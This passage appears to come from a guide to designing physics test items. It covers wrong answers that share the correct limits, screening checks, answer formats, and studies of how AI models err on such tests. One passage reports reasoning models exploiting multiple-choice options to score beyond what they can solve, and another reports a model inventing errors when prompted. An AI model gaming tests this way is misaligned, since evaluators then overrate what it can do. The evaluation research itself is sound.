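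A published approximant can become a test item only if the quantity it approximates has an exact formula, so that the designer can calculate how far the approximant is from the correct value. Banks and Torres report a largest difference of 0.042 for the thermal free energy of a theory related to the one that describes quarks and gluons, but they did not have the correct value, so this is the distance to the nearer of the two expansions. They also approximate a Bessel function, which has an exact formula, and find close agreement.

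The denominator of a Padé approximant may also become zero at some intermediate value, which makes the formula infinite there. Leung and Murakowski met this problem when they fitted the energy levels of pairs of heavy quarks. The sum of squared deviations rose from below 1 at second order to 240 at third order, mainly because more of these false infinities appeared. A designer should plot each approximant before using it, because a solver would notice an infinity at once.

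### Mistakes in the physics

The remaining recipes start from a wrong physical step, so the limits come out right without any fitting or with one small adjustment.

**Dropping a cross term.** In a thin mixture of two gases, the leading correction to the ideal gas law is proportional to

$$B=y^2B_{11}+2y(1-y)B_{12}+(1-y)^2B_{22},$$

where $y$ is the share of molecules that belong to gas 1. The coefficients describe encounters between two molecules of gas 1, between unlike molecules, and between two molecules of gas 2. The control parameter is the ratio $r=y/(1-y)$, and at either extreme only one gas is left. A solver who works out each gas's correction separately and adds them, as is correct for the pressures of ideal gases, loses the middle term and still gets both limits right. If all three coefficients are equal, the answer is 17% too low at $r=0.1$ and 50% too low at $r=1$. Adding the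 intensities of two waves that arrive in phase, instead of adding their amplitudes, causes the same loss.

**Using the average too early.** In the Landau–Zener problem, the probability of switching is $1-e^{-z}$. Suppose that an experiment contains many molecules whose couplings differ, so that $z$ follows an exponential distribution with mean $Z$. The correct average probability is

$$\int_0^\infty\left(1-e^{-z}\right)\frac{e^{-z/Z}}{Z}\,dz=\frac{Z}{1+Z}.$$

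A solver who puts the mean into the original formula gets $1-e^{-Z}$. This and the correct average both approach $Z$ for weak coupling and 1 for strong coupling, but at $Z=1$ the correct average is 0.500 and the wrong answer is 0.632. Their ratio is the same function as in the radiation example, so the separation again peaks at 29.8% near $Z=1.79$. The limits agree because the probability is proportional to $z$ when $z$ is small and constant when $z$ is large. If it were proportional to $z^2$ at small $z$, the correct average would contain the mean of $z^2$, which is $2Z^2$ for this distribution, while the wrong answer would contain $Z^2$, and a check of the weak-coupling limit would expose the mistake.

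**Putting a wrong factor inside a saturating function.** The permittivity of a liquid measures how strongly its molecules respond to an electric field. In Debye's model of a liquid, it falls with the angular frequency $\omega$ of the field as

$$\varepsilon=\varepsilon_\infty+\frac{\varepsilon_0-\varepsilon_\infty}{1+(\omega\tau)^2},$$

where $\tau$ is the time the molecules need to turn. For water, $\varepsilon_0$ is about 80 and $\varepsilon_\infty$ about 5. Using the frequency in cycles per second in place of $\omega$, a common slip, puts a factor of $1/2\pi$ inside the fraction. At $\omega\tau=1$ the correct value is 42.5 and the slip gives 78, which is 84% too high. Both limits are constants, so the factor does not affect them. Where a limit depends on the control parameter, the same slip is easy to catch. For instance, writing $\tanh(2kh)$ for water waves doubles the result in shallow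 water.

One way to construct a wrong answer with the correct limits is to adapt a formula from a similar system. Take a magnetic moment in a field, and let $x$ be its magnetic energy divided by the thermal energy. If the moment can point in any direction, the average magnetisation, as a share of its maximum, is $\coth x-1/x$. If it can point only along the field or against it, the answer is $\tanh x$, which many students learn first. A solver who remembers $\tanh$ and adjusts it to match the known weak-field result $x/3$ will write $\tanh(x/3)$. This formula is correct in the weak-field and strong-field limits, but it is 13% too high at $x=3$ and 16% too high near $x=5$.

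*LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives direct evidence that AI models import formulas. It tested 39 models on 75 problems in quantum field theory and sorted the wrong responses by type. One type, called strong-prior errors, consists of responses that use a familiar formula or convention where the problem specifies another. In the paper's example, Kimi K3 derived the requested charge correctly and then multiplied it by a constant to match the usual textbook definition. A limit check would catch that error, since a wrong overall factor appears in both limits. An imported formula gives a wrong answer with the correct limits only if the solver rescales it to fit them or the system it came from happens to have the same limits.

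### The trade-off between shared terms and separation

A wrong answer that matches more terms at the ends is harder to reject there, but it is usually closer to the reference answer in the middle. The table gives the largest separation between the two answers for two families of formulas. The number of matched terms includes those whose coefficient is zero.

| Terms matched at each end | Two-state energy | Quartic integral |
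|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 8.0% |
| 2 | 6.1% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 0.085% |

The energy formulas are the three Padé approximants above. A fourth, with one more term at each end, is only 0.17% off. The formulas for the integral are square roots of ratios of polynomials in $\sqrt g$. The first is $J_{-2}$ and the third is one of Honda's. Honda's results extend this family to five terms, where the error averaged over the whole range is about 300,000 times smaller than with one term.

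A grader with a 5% tolerance would accept the energy formula that matches three terms, and rightly, because it is a good approximation. A designer who wants wrong answers that also pass a comparison of first corrections therefore needs a quantity that is hard to interpolate. The radiation spectrum is barely sufficient, with a separation of 8.2% after one further match at each end. For the quartic integral, the designer would need a tolerance below 1% and reference values accurate enough to support it.

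Some formulas avoid the trade-off. Honda builds three formulas for the quartic integral that each match three terms at each end, and the largest errors of two of them differ by a factor of 22. A designer who chooses the less accurate of these two gets the larger error without matching fewer terms. Adding a multiple of a term such as $e^{-x-1/x}$, which changes neither expansion, can separate the wrong answer from the correct one by any amount. But no solver would write such a term by mistake, so it can show only that a check can miss a wrong answer, not that solvers make errors the check would miss.

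### Collecting real mistakes

The most reliable way to make wrong answers plausible is to take them from people and models that attempted the problem. *PhysUniBench* (2025), a set of undergraduate physics problems, does this for problems that one model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, consistently got wrong. For each of these problems, the wrong options are three of the model's 16 incorrect answers, chosen at random.

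In *OmniVCBench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) use a more careful procedure for questions about cell biology, and most of it carries over to physics. They run each model in a mixed pool 12 times on the open question and keep the responses that score at most 2 out of 5, preferring errors that several models share. A model then rewrites each error to match the correct answer in style and detail without correcting it, and a reviewer selects five that are wrong, relevant and distinct. Each wrong answer must be 0.95 to 1.25 times as long as the correct one, so that length doesn't reveal which is correct. Three annotators must all approve the item. In physics, the designer would also have to compute the limits and separation of each collected formula, since many real mistakes have the wrong limit at one end and so can't be used.

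The mixed pool is important because a single model may make only one mistake on a question. In *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory*, Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026) asked each of three models 21 multiple-choice questions on relative motion, 30 times per question, and compared their answers with those of 267 students. When a model failed a question, it nearly always chose the same wrong option, while students' errors were spread over several. On a question about fluid on a slope, GPT-5.2 chose one wrong option in 93% of its attempts, but its accuracy rose from 7% to 90% when its reasoning mode was set to the highest level.

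Strong models also make few errors. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, twelve models scored above 95%, and a score of 98.7% on 75 problems means only one wrong answer. Weaker models make many more errors, but they mostly get the physics wrong, whereas the strongest models' errors tend to be calculation slips, imported formulas or answers to a slightly different question. A designer who wants to test the strongest models should therefore not rely on errors from weaker ones. Crossover problems may produce more errors than standard ones, but the designer has to try them to find out.

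Each collected error needs rechecking, because some answers marked wrong are correct. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) separates model failures from faulty problems and faulty grading, and gives examples of both. In one example, about two spacecraft moving through a flowing medium, the official answer is an expression that always equals zero. Poor wording can also produce errors that have nothing to do with the physics. In the study by Tufino and colleagues, the English translation of one question used the word "comoving", and GPT-5.2 got it wrong in 97% of attempts, although 87% of the students had answered it correctly. When the researchers replaced the word with "attached", the model was right 80% of the time.

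Students' written work is also worth collecting. *Using an LLM to Investigate Students' Explanations on Conceptual Physics Questions* (2025) reports that students' explanations contained mistakes missing from the ready-made options, such as identifying the wrong type of collision. Asking a model to imitate students is a poor substitute. In *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026), a study of mathematics questions, simulated and real students had the same most common wrong answer on only 31% to 47% of questions, slightly better than chance.

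### Inventing and planting mistakes

Invented errors take less work to produce, and the designer can control their size. Abram (2026), in *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems*, proposes planting errors in physics papers and asking an AI system to find them. Randomly flipping a sign is too crude because a system can detect, without understanding any physics, that one line no longer follows from the previous one. Abram therefore recommends errors that are algebraically self-consistent but physically wrong, such as using the wrong dispersion relation or applying a formula outside its range of validity.

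The early-averaging mistake fits this description. The designer replaces the varying $z$ by its mean in the first line of the derivation, and every later line follows correctly. Neither an algebra check nor a check of the leading behaviour can find the error. Abram warns that someone must confirm that a planted error is not just an acceptable variation. For a crossover formula, the designer only has to compute the separation. Abram also distinguishes between telling a system that a paper contains an error and asking it to review the paper. The second task is harder and more realistic because the system must also decide whether anything is wrong.

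Planted errors can be graded by size. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted 357 errors in astrophysics and machine-learning papers, and almost every AI reviewer found more of them on average as the errors went from subtle to blatant. A designer could build a similar scale by changing $n$ in the power recipe or the weights in a mixture.

*Scientific Logicality Enriched Methodology for LLM Reasoning* (2026) includes a sensible instruction for using a model to invent errors: each wrong option in a physics question should correspond to a specific slip in the derivation, such as a dropped term or a wrong limit. But models often fail to work out the consequences of a slip correctly. According to *LookAlike* (2025), they can name a plausible mathematical error and then give a wrong answer that does not follow from it. In one case, the stated error leads to 5.2, but the model wrote 12. The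 designer can let the model suggest the slip but should compute the resulting formula with algebra software.

Models also tend to make the errors they invent easy to spot. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) reports that a model asked to insert an error often flagged the error in the text or made one that looked unnatural. *FLAWS* (2025), a collection of 713 errors that models inserted into scientific papers, lists avoiding such signs among the main difficulties of building the collection.

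Plausibility alone is also a misleading standard. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), annotators mistook 84% of the model-generated faulty programs for human work and rated them more plausible than real students' programs (4.27 against 3.78). The generated programs mostly contained one clean, textbook-style bug, and two types of bug made up 68% of them. Real errors were messier and more varied. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) describes a similar pattern in quiz questions, where the wrong options from different models resembled each other but not the ones people had written. These studies concern programming and quizzes, but there is no obvious reason crossover formulas should differ.

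A designer will usually need both invented and collected errors for a new problem. Invented errors are available before anyone has attempted the problem, and they can test whether the grader rejects an error of known size. Collected errors show which mistakes solvers make, including some that fit none of the recipes. The designer should label every wrong answer with its origin, because the two kinds cannot be pooled to calculate a false-pass rate. Every formula built by these recipes passes a check of the leading behaviour by construction, so a set made only of such formulas would have a 100% false-pass rate on that check, however rarely real solvers make such mistakes.

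## Screening the wrong answers with cheap checks

The claim that a wrong answer "shares all the limits" is clear only if the designer lists the checks the answer has to pass. Two formulas can reach the same value at an extreme but approach it differently, so both would pass a check of the limiting value, but a check of how they approach it could distinguish them.

### Two heat capacities with the same limiting values

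Einstein's model of a crystal treats its $N$ atoms as $3N$ independent oscillators that all have the same frequency. An "Einstein temperature" $\theta_E$ expresses that frequency, and the heat capacity is

$$\frac{C}{3Nk_B}=\frac{y^2e^y}{(e^y-1)^2},\qquad y=\frac{\theta_E}{T}.$$

Debye's model averages the same expression over a range of frequencies. With $u=\Theta/T$, it gives

$$\frac{C}{3Nk_B}=\frac{3}{u^3}\int_0^u\frac{x^4e^x}{(e^x-1)^2}\,dx.$$

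The University of Oxford lecture notes *Heat capacities of solids* derive both limits of both formulas. Each formula tends to $3Nk_B$ in a hot crystal and to zero in a cold one. A designer who checks only limiting values would conclude that the formulas agree in both limits.

Near absolute zero, however, Debye's heat capacity falls as $T^3$, which matches experiments according to UNLV's *The Einstein and Debye Models of Solids*, while Einstein's falls exponentially. Setting $\theta_E=0.775\,\Theta$ makes the first high-temperature corrections of the two formulas equal, and they then agree to 0.03% at $T=\Theta$. Einstein's formula is 5.6% too low at $T=\Theta/4$, 66% too low at $\Theta/10$ and more than 200 times too small at $\Theta/20$. It shares Debye's limiting values but not the leading behaviour at low temperature, so any solver who remembers the $T^3$ law can reject it.

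Debye's formula is only approximate for a real crystal between the low- and high-temperature limits, so a question that uses it as the reference answer has to name the Debye model.

### Ten checks, roughly from weakest to strongest

| Check | Cost | Prior knowledge | Errors it catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | Seconds | Dimensions of each quantity | Missing or extra dimensional factors |
| Limiting value | A minute | The value at an extreme | Terms that should vanish but do not |
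| Limiting power law | A minute | How the quantity scales there | Wrong exponents, exponentials in place of powers |
| Numerical factor | Minutes | Full solution of the limiting case | Factors such as 2 or $2\pi$ |
| First correction | Minutes to months | A next-order calculation | Interpolations that match only leading terms |
| Sign and monotonicity | A quick plot | Bounds, or the direction of change | False infinities and false peaks |
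| Symmetry or duality | One substitution | A change that leaves the physics alone | Terms that the symmetry forbids |
| Exactly solvable point | One substitution | The answer in one special case | Dropped cross terms |
| Sum rule | One integral | The correct total | Errors that do not cancel across the range |
| Governing equation | A few derivatives | The equation itself | Almost everything |

The units check needs the least knowledge but leaves the most undetermined. Hofmann, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Sensemaking of physics equations*, note that $a\sqrt{l/g}$ passes it as the period of a pendulum for any number $a$. Checking a limiting value can catch a wrong numerical factor. Gonzalez, Kondrashuk and colleagues (2019), in *Analytic expressions for Debye functions and the heat capacity of a solid*, give a closed form for the crystal's thermal energy divided by $3Nk_BT$. One line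 of the article has a factor of 24 where its general formula gives 18. Both are pure numbers, so the units are fine, but with 24 the expression tends to 4/3 instead of 1 at high temperature.

All the checks after units require the checker to know something about the physical situation. *Prompting Special-Case Analysis in Classical Mechanics* describes a special case as one whose solution is already known or can be intuited. Hofmann and colleagues give the example of a block on a slope with friction. An angle of 90° is useful because the block must then fall freely, but 27° is useless because nobody knows the acceleration there without the formula or a measurement. Most points inside a crossover are like the slope at 27°. A grader with the reference answer can check them, but a solver usually can't.

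Whether a symmetry check catches a wrong answer depends on which symmetry is used. In the two-state system, whose upper energy is $\sqrt{1+\lambda^2}$, swapping the two field components relates small $\lambda$ to large $\lambda$. This relation, called a duality, requires $E(\lambda)=\lambda E(1/\lambda)$. The wrong formula $1+\lambda$ satisfies it, although it is 41% too high at $\lambda=1$. Reversing one component changes $\lambda$ to $-\lambda$ and must leave the energy unchanged, and $1+\lambda$ fails this second check.

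Even a well-chosen symmetry may fix only some of the values. *PhySense* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a set of physics problems for AI models, includes a five-by-five grid of resistors with a voltage $V$ across opposite corners. A reflection shows at once that several nodes are at $V/2$, but for two other nodes it shows only that their voltages add up to $V$. The tempting guesses $V/4$ and $3V/4$ satisfy that condition, but the correct values are $0.3298V$ and $0.6702V$. Finding them requires solving equations for 22 unknown voltages.

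A solvable special case can be a powerful check when it fixes a parameter other than the control parameter. For example, one wrong answer for the gas mixture omits encounters between unlike molecules. If the two gases are identical, the correction to the ideal gas law cannot depend on the mixing ratio, but this wrong answer makes the correction half its correct value in an equal mixture. The check takes one line and works in the middle of the crossover, so a designer who uses this wrong answer cannot claim that it passes special-case checks.

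A sum rule fixes the area under a curve. In classical physics, a crystal's heat capacity is $3Nk_B$ at every temperature. The area between that constant and the true curve equals the zero-point energy, the energy the vibrations still have at absolute zero. In Debye's model this is $\tfrac98Nk_B\Theta$. The wrong version of the radiation spectrum fails a similar check because its total is 8 instead of 6.49.

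Substituting a candidate into the governing equation is the strictest check. The quartic integral $J(g)$ satisfies

$$16g^2J''+(4+32g)J'+3J=0,$$

which takes three integrations by parts to derive. The interpolation $J_{-4}$ leaves $-0.13$ on the left at $g=1$, where the correct function leaves zero.

### Building the pass table

The designer first runs every check on the reference answer. If it fails one, either the check or the reference answer contains a mistake, which the designer has to find before going further. The designer then runs the same checks on each wrong answer and records the results in a table with one column per formula.

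For the crystal, with $a=4\pi^4/5\approx77.9$, three interpolations can join Einstein's formula as candidates:

$$P_1=\frac{1}{1+u^3/a},\qquad P_2=\frac{1}{1+u^2/20+u^3/a},\qquad P_3=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+u^2/10+u^6/a^2}}.$$

$P_1$ is the power recipe with $n=-1$. The other two contain an extra term that reproduces the first correction at high temperature, where Debye's formula begins $1-u^2/20+u^4/560$. That series contains only even powers of $u$, because $x^2e^x/(e^x-1)^2$ stays the same when $x$ changes sign, and this provides a symmetry check. The sum-rule row gives the area in units of $3Nk_B\Theta$.

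| Check | Debye | Einstein, $\theta_E=0.775\,\Theta$ | $P_1$ | $P_2$ | $P_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Limiting values, 0 and 1 | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| $T^3$ law, cold end | pass | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| Factor 77.9, cold end | pass | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| First correction, hot end | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| First correction, cold end | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail |
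| Rises steadily with $T$ | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Even powers of $u$, hot end | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| Sum rule | 0.375 | 0.387, fail | 0.283, fail | 0.431, fail | 0.359, fail |
| Value at $T=\Theta/4$ | 0.503 | 0.475 | 0.549 | 0.381 | 0.553 |

The designer keeps a wrong answer only if it passes every check that the test is meant to defeat. If those checks are units and limiting values, all four wrong answers qualify. If they also include the leading behaviour at low and high temperature, Einstein's formula fails. Adding the high-temperature correction and the even powers leaves only $P_3$, which is still 9.9% too high at $T=\Theta/4$. None of the four qualifies if the checks include sum rules.

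The table also shows that the order of strength is only approximate. Einstein's formula passes the symmetry check that $P_1$ and $P_2$ fail, because it is built from the right kind of oscillator, but it fails the power law, which is usually a weaker check. A formula that passes more checks is also not always closer to the reference answer. $P_2$ passes one more check than $P_1$, yet at $T=\Theta/4$ it is 24% too low, while $P_1$ is 9.1% too high.

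Adjusting a free parameter can move a wrong answer from one row to another. Lowering $\theta_E$ from $0.775\,\Theta$ to $0.75\,\Theta$ makes Einstein's formula satisfy the sum rule exactly, but makes its high-temperature correction 6% too small. The designer therefore has to record each formula's parameter values along with its name.

### Numerical limit checks that stop too early

Software often tests a limit by evaluating a formula at one large or small value of the control parameter. This can reject a correct formula that approaches its limit slowly. *Fastest Frozen Temperature for a Thermodynamic System* (2020) reports that Debye's heat capacity at $T=\Theta$ is 0.952 of its limiting value. A check at that temperature with a 2% tolerance would reject the reference answer but accept $P_1$, which is 1.3% below the limit there.

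A similar problem occurs at low temperatures. The same article gives $0.164\,\Theta$ as the temperature below which the $T^3$ law holds. At that temperature the heat capacity is 0.257 of its maximum, but the $T^3$ law predicts 0.344, which is 34% too high. The prediction is still 2.8% too high at $0.1\,\Theta$, but by $0.05\,\Theta$ the error is below 0.002%, because the difference shrinks exponentially.

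Testing much further out causes other failures. At $T=\Theta/1000$, Einstein's formula contains $e^{775}$, which is too large for double-precision arithmetic. A program that evaluates the formula as written may return an error or a non-numeric value, which a careless grader will count as a wrong limit.

Taking the limit with algebra software avoids both problems when the formula is simple enough. Otherwise the designer can evaluate the formula at several points and check how quickly its difference from the limit shrinks. For Debye's formula, the difference from 1 is 0.048 at $T=\Theta$, 0.0124 at $2\Theta$ and 0.0031 at $4\Theta$. It falls by about a factor of four at each doubling, as a correction proportional to $1/T^2$ should. The difference for $P_1$ falls by a factor of eight, so evaluating it at these three temperatures confirms its limit and shows that its first correction is wrong.

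### Limits that are correct but uninformative

A limit can also be correct but almost useless as a check. Hofmann and colleagues consider an object falling through air with drag proportional to its speed. Letting gravity become infinite gives an infinite final speed, which is reasonable, but many wrong formulas give the same result. They cite *Student sense-making on homework in a sophomore mechanics course* (Hahn, Emigh and colleagues, 2017) for the finding that learners often choose such cases. For the crystal, checking that the heat capacity vanishes at absolute zero is just as weak, because every positive power of $T$ satisfies it.

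The area of an ellipse with half-axes $a$ and $b$ shows why the choice of limit matters. In interviews by Eichenlaub and Redish, every student given this problem tried $a=b$, which turns the ellipse into a circle. Nobody tried $a\to0$ without prompting, although most used it correctly when the interviewer suggested a long, skinny ellipse. The wrong formula $\pi(a^2+b^2)/2$ passes the $a=b$ test but fails the $a\to0$ test. Another wrong formula, $2\pi a^2b^2/(a^2+b^2)$, passes both but is 20% too low when one axis is twice the other.

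Other research suggests that solvers run fewer checks than the designer's list contains. Sikorski, White and Landay (2017), in *Uptake of solution checks by undergraduate physics students*, found that all the students in an advanced electromagnetism course could check answers in several ways, but they turned most easily to units and made very little use of numerical values. Lenz, Emigh and Gire interviewed eleven introductory students for *Surprise! students don't do special-case analysis when unaware of it*, and Hofmann and colleagues describe special-case analysis as almost absent from such students' reflections. The 31 physicists whom Hofmann and colleagues surveyed at one university rated the difficulty of limiting cases for students at 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.30 for units.

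Experts choose better limits but can still get the answer wrong. A limit in which one factor disappears cannot show how that factor combines with another. In *When physical intuition fails*, Singh (2016) gave twenty physics professors an unfamiliar introductory problem under time pressure. They began systematically, using tools such as conservation laws and limiting cases, but then made wrong predictions based on only one of two equally important factors.

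No procedure picks out the informative limits automatically. White and Sikorski's *Student Learning and Limiting Case Analysis* defines limiting case analysis as comparing an expression with intuition or other knowledge "in an appropriate limit", and stresses that it is not algorithmic. The designer has to write out each limit by hand and state which quantities stay fixed. To judge whether a limit is useful, the designer can check whether it rejects at least one plausible wrong answer. A limit that rejects none adds a row to the pass table without strengthening the claim.

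### When a stronger check is still cheap

One objection to this approach is that a better checker would catch most of these wrong answers by comparing first corrections or applying a sum rule. This is largely true for the crystal, where the sum rule alone rules out all four wrong answers. Whether this weakens the test depends on how much work the stronger check takes.

Expanding a proposed formula by one more term is nearly always easy. Finding the correct term to compare it with can be harder, but sometimes that is easy too. On the axis of a charged ring of radius $R$, the potential at distance $z$ from the centre is proportional to $1/\sqrt{R^2+z^2}$. Oregon State University's *Wrap-Up*, a page of course notes, expands this near the centre, and the first correction, $-z^2/2R^2$ relative to the leading term, follows from the binomial series. The mistake of averaging too early in the Landau–Zener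 problem is also easy to expose. The probability begins $z-z^2/2$, and the mean of $z^2$ is $2Z^2$, so the correct average begins $Z-Z^2$, whereas the wrong answer begins $Z-Z^2/2$.

The form of an answer can also affect how hard a limit is to check. Gonzalez and colleagues give two equivalent closed forms for the Debye function. One contains powers of $e^{\Theta/T}$, which grow without bound as the crystal cools, and they say its cold limit is not easy to obtain directly. The other contains powers of $e^{-\Theta/T}$, which vanish as the crystal cools and leave the limiting expression.

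For other quantities, finding the first correction is a research problem. For gas flow in a tube, a solver can look up the constant 1.02 for the standard case, but if the designer changes the scattering at the wall, the solver must work out a new constant from a kinetic equation. For the polaron, Das Sarma needed a whole article to obtain one more coefficient of the small-coupling series.

The sum rule for the crystal is easy to apply because calculating the zero-point energy requires only the average vibration frequency, which is three quarters of the maximum in Debye's model. If finding the total requires integrating the reference answer, the checker must already have solved the problem. Substituting an answer into a governing equation is easy when the question states the equation, but harder when the solver has to derive it.

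It is sensible to count a check as a second derivation if the checker has to work out the crossover to get the comparison value. People slip from checking into deriving without noticing. Akinyemi and Thompson (2018), in *Introductory student interpretation of validity checks of expressions*, gave students a formula for a block's speed on a ramp with friction and asked how they would judge whether it made sense. Among 214 written responses and 12 interviews, deriving the expression again was one of the common approaches.

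If a strong check is cheap for the chosen quantity, the designer should include it and see whether any wrong answer survives. $P_2$ and $P_3$ belong to the family

$$\left[1+\frac{n\,u^2}{20}+\left(\frac{u^3}{a}\right)^n\right]^{-1/n}$$

with $n=1$ and $n=2$. Setting $n\approx1.58$ satisfies the sum rule while keeping the leading behaviour and the hot-end correction. But it also reduces the largest error to about 7%, compared with 33% for $P_2$ and 10% for $P_3$, and it gives up the even powers that $P_3$ had. With a 5% tolerance, that leaves little margin. The crystal is therefore a good quantity for a test of leading-behaviour checks and a poor one for a test of sum rules.

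## Wording the question and choosing the answer format

With a reference answer and a screened set of wrong answers, the designer can write the question. The modified water-wave problem, with a layer of lighter fluid of thickness $h$ between deep water and a rigid lid, is a convenient example. With $q=kh$, its reference answer is

$$\frac{\omega^2}{gk}=\frac{1}{2+\coth q},$$

which is 0.196 at $q=1/3$. The tempting wrong formula $\tfrac13\tanh 3q$ gives 0.254 there.

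The designer can ask for a formula valid at every $q$, the numerical value at $q=1/3$, a choice among several formulas, or a judgment of whether a given derivation is correct.

| Format | What it measures | Success rate of a blind guess | What can leak the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula for all $q$ | Deriving the whole crossover | Near zero | Answer templates, earlier sub-questions |
| Number at one point | Getting one value right, by any method | About 6% | A remark that the point lies between the limits |
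| Choice among four formulas | Recognising the right formula | 25% | The options |
| Verdict on a derivation | Judging someone else's work | 50% | A request to "find the error" |

The 6% assumes a tolerance of 5% and a guess spread evenly between 0 and 1/3, the largest value the quantity can take.

### Asking for a formula or a number

Asking for a formula demands the most of a solver, but the solver can still interpolate between the limits. Only values inside the crossover can expose $\tfrac13\tanh 3q$ as wrong. An answer template can also hint at the answer, for example by listing the functions the solver may use. In CritPt, Zhu and colleagues first let the model solve the problem in its own words, then ask it to copy the answer into a template. If an answer has too many equivalent forms, they ask for a Python function and run it on test cases. A function also suits quantities without a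 closed form, such as the energy of the quartic oscillator, because it can compute the value for any coupling.

Sub-questions can also leak information, though less obviously. CritPt divides each challenge into two to four smaller tasks, some of which ask for a special case such as a high-temperature limit. GPT-5 scored 15.3% on the smaller tasks when it had only its own earlier answers to use, and 20.0% when it was given the correct ones. In a crossover problem, asking for the two limits first would give the solver everything needed for an interpolation, so it is better to ask about them in a separate session.

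A numerical answer is easier to grade and allows any method, including solving the equations numerically. But a wrong formula may happen to give the correct value at the chosen point. Asking for values at both $q=1/3$ and $q=1$ makes this less likely and cuts the success rate of blind guessing to about 0.5%. Most guesses are informed, though. At $q=1/3$, a solver who knows the limits and joins them with the power recipe gets 0.167 for $n=-1$, which is 15% too low, and 0.236 for $n=-2$, which is 20% too high.

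### Offering a choice of formulas

Multiple-choice questions are the easiest to grade, but they show the solver the right answer. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to pick the correct option without seeing the question. It scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, a general test with ten options per question. They also found that another model's multiple-choice results on hard mathematics problems agreed poorly with a check of its free answers (0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), mostly because the model chose correctly on problems it could not solve without seeing the options.

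Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, measured this effect in 27 models. If a model answers a share $F$ of the questions correctly without options, and guesses the rest when it sees $k$ options, its score should be

$$F+\frac{1-F}{k}.$$

A model that solves 40% of the problems unaided should score 55% with four options, because it can guess a quarter of the rest correctly. If it scores 70%, the extra 15 points count as exploitation of the options. Large models that could reason after seeing the options gained substantially from such exploitation. Replacing one option with "none of the above", which was sometimes the right answer, reduced the gain. Making the wrong options harder did not reliably reduce it, which is discouraging for designers who hope to prevent exploitation with wrong answers that share the correct limits.

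In the wave problem, a solver with some experience can reject two of the options without deriving anything. The lid is a distance $h$ from the boundary, so the solver expects $\tanh kh$ or $\coth kh$ in the answer, which rules out $\tfrac13\tanh 3q$ and $q/(1+3q)$. The designer can add $1/(\coth q+2\tanh q)$, which contains the expected functions, has the same leading behaviour as the correct answer at both ends and is 36% too high at $q=1/3$. However, a plot would show that this option rises slightly above 1/3 before settling there.

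### Asking for a verdict

If every derivation contains an error, a solver who calls them all wrong gets full marks. So the designer has to include correct derivations, preferably about half of the total. It also helps to ask anyone who answers "wrong" for the correct value at $q=1/3$, so that a lucky guess of "wrong" earns no marks.

The wording of the request strongly affects how many errors a model finds. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two models found 12.1% of the known errors in a set of manuscripts with an ordinary review prompt, and 22.2% with one that emphasised verification. More pointed wording can also produce false alarms. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested prompts for models that judge a chain of reasoning. The models found 31% of omissions when asked a general question about errors, and 79% when given a prompt based on a list of error types,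 without more false alarms. They found 90% with a prompt aimed at omissions, but false alarms on sound reasoning rose from 20% to 50%.

Telling the solver how many errors to expect is worse still. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, Yang (2026) gave six models passages with grammatical errors and stated an error count that was two too high or two too low. Switching between these counts, a difference of four, changed the number of errors that the GPT and Claude models reported by 3.3 to 3.7. GPT-4o found one real error in a passage that contained four. When told there were six, it reported the same error and invented five more. The stated count barely affected the two Gemini models. Yang recommends leaving it out of the prompt.

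Abram points out that a reviewer may find a real mistake that nobody planted. An automatic grader would count this as a false alarm, so a person has to read such objections before scoring them.

For most purposes, the best answer format is a set of numerical values at two or three crossover points, or a function if the test is about the whole curve. The other two formats are useful for studying how solvers recognise or review formulas, but their scores are weak evidence of whether a solver can derive one.

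### What to state and what to leave out

A detail belongs in the question if leaving it out would let two competent solvers reach different correct answers. The rigid lid is such a detail, because if the top of the upper fluid were open to the air, the slower of the two possible waves would obey $1/(1+2\coth q)$, which is 0.138 at $q=1/3$ instead of 0.196. The sentence "note that neither limiting formula applies here" doesn't change the correct answer. It is only a hint about which mistake to avoid, so it should be left out.

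Here is a version that follows this rule:

> A fluid of density $\rho/2$ fills a layer of thickness $h$ between a rigid horizontal lid and infinitely deep water of density $\rho$ below it. Small-amplitude waves travel along the boundary between the fluids, which are otherwise at rest. Neglect viscosity and surface tension. Let $g$ be the acceleration due to gravity, $\omega$ the angular frequency and $k$ the wavenumber, $2\pi$ divided by the wavelength. Calculate $\omega^2/gk$ at $kh=1/3$ with a relative error below 1%.

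The matched control changes only one number, from $kh=1/3$ to $kh=5$, where the thick-layer formula is accurate. If the crossover version also contained the phrase "be careful" or the word "intermediate" to describe the regime, the comparison would no longer be fair. Titles and file names should not contain such words either.

Unstated conventions are a common fault. *SciCode-Verified* (Hu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) classified 262 defects in a benchmark of scientific programming problems. Finding 177 of them required knowledge of physics or mathematics, and the largest group among these, 77, consisted of conventions that the question left open. In one problem, two valid ways of factoring a matrix differ by a sign in the last column. The question allowed both, but the grader accepted only one. Another 13 defects were overly tight tolerances, including one finer than ordinary computer arithmetic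 can represent. After Hu and colleagues corrected the benchmark, twelve models' accuracy on its sub-problems rose from 45–60% to 84–98%.

In a crossover problem, an unstated convention can change the answer without changing either limit. For example, a question might ask for the permittivity of water when "the frequency times $\tau$ equals 1", where $\tau$ is the time the molecules need to turn. The answer is 42.5 if "frequency" means angular frequency, but 6.9 if it means cycles per second. A reviewer who tests only the limits will not notice the ambiguity.

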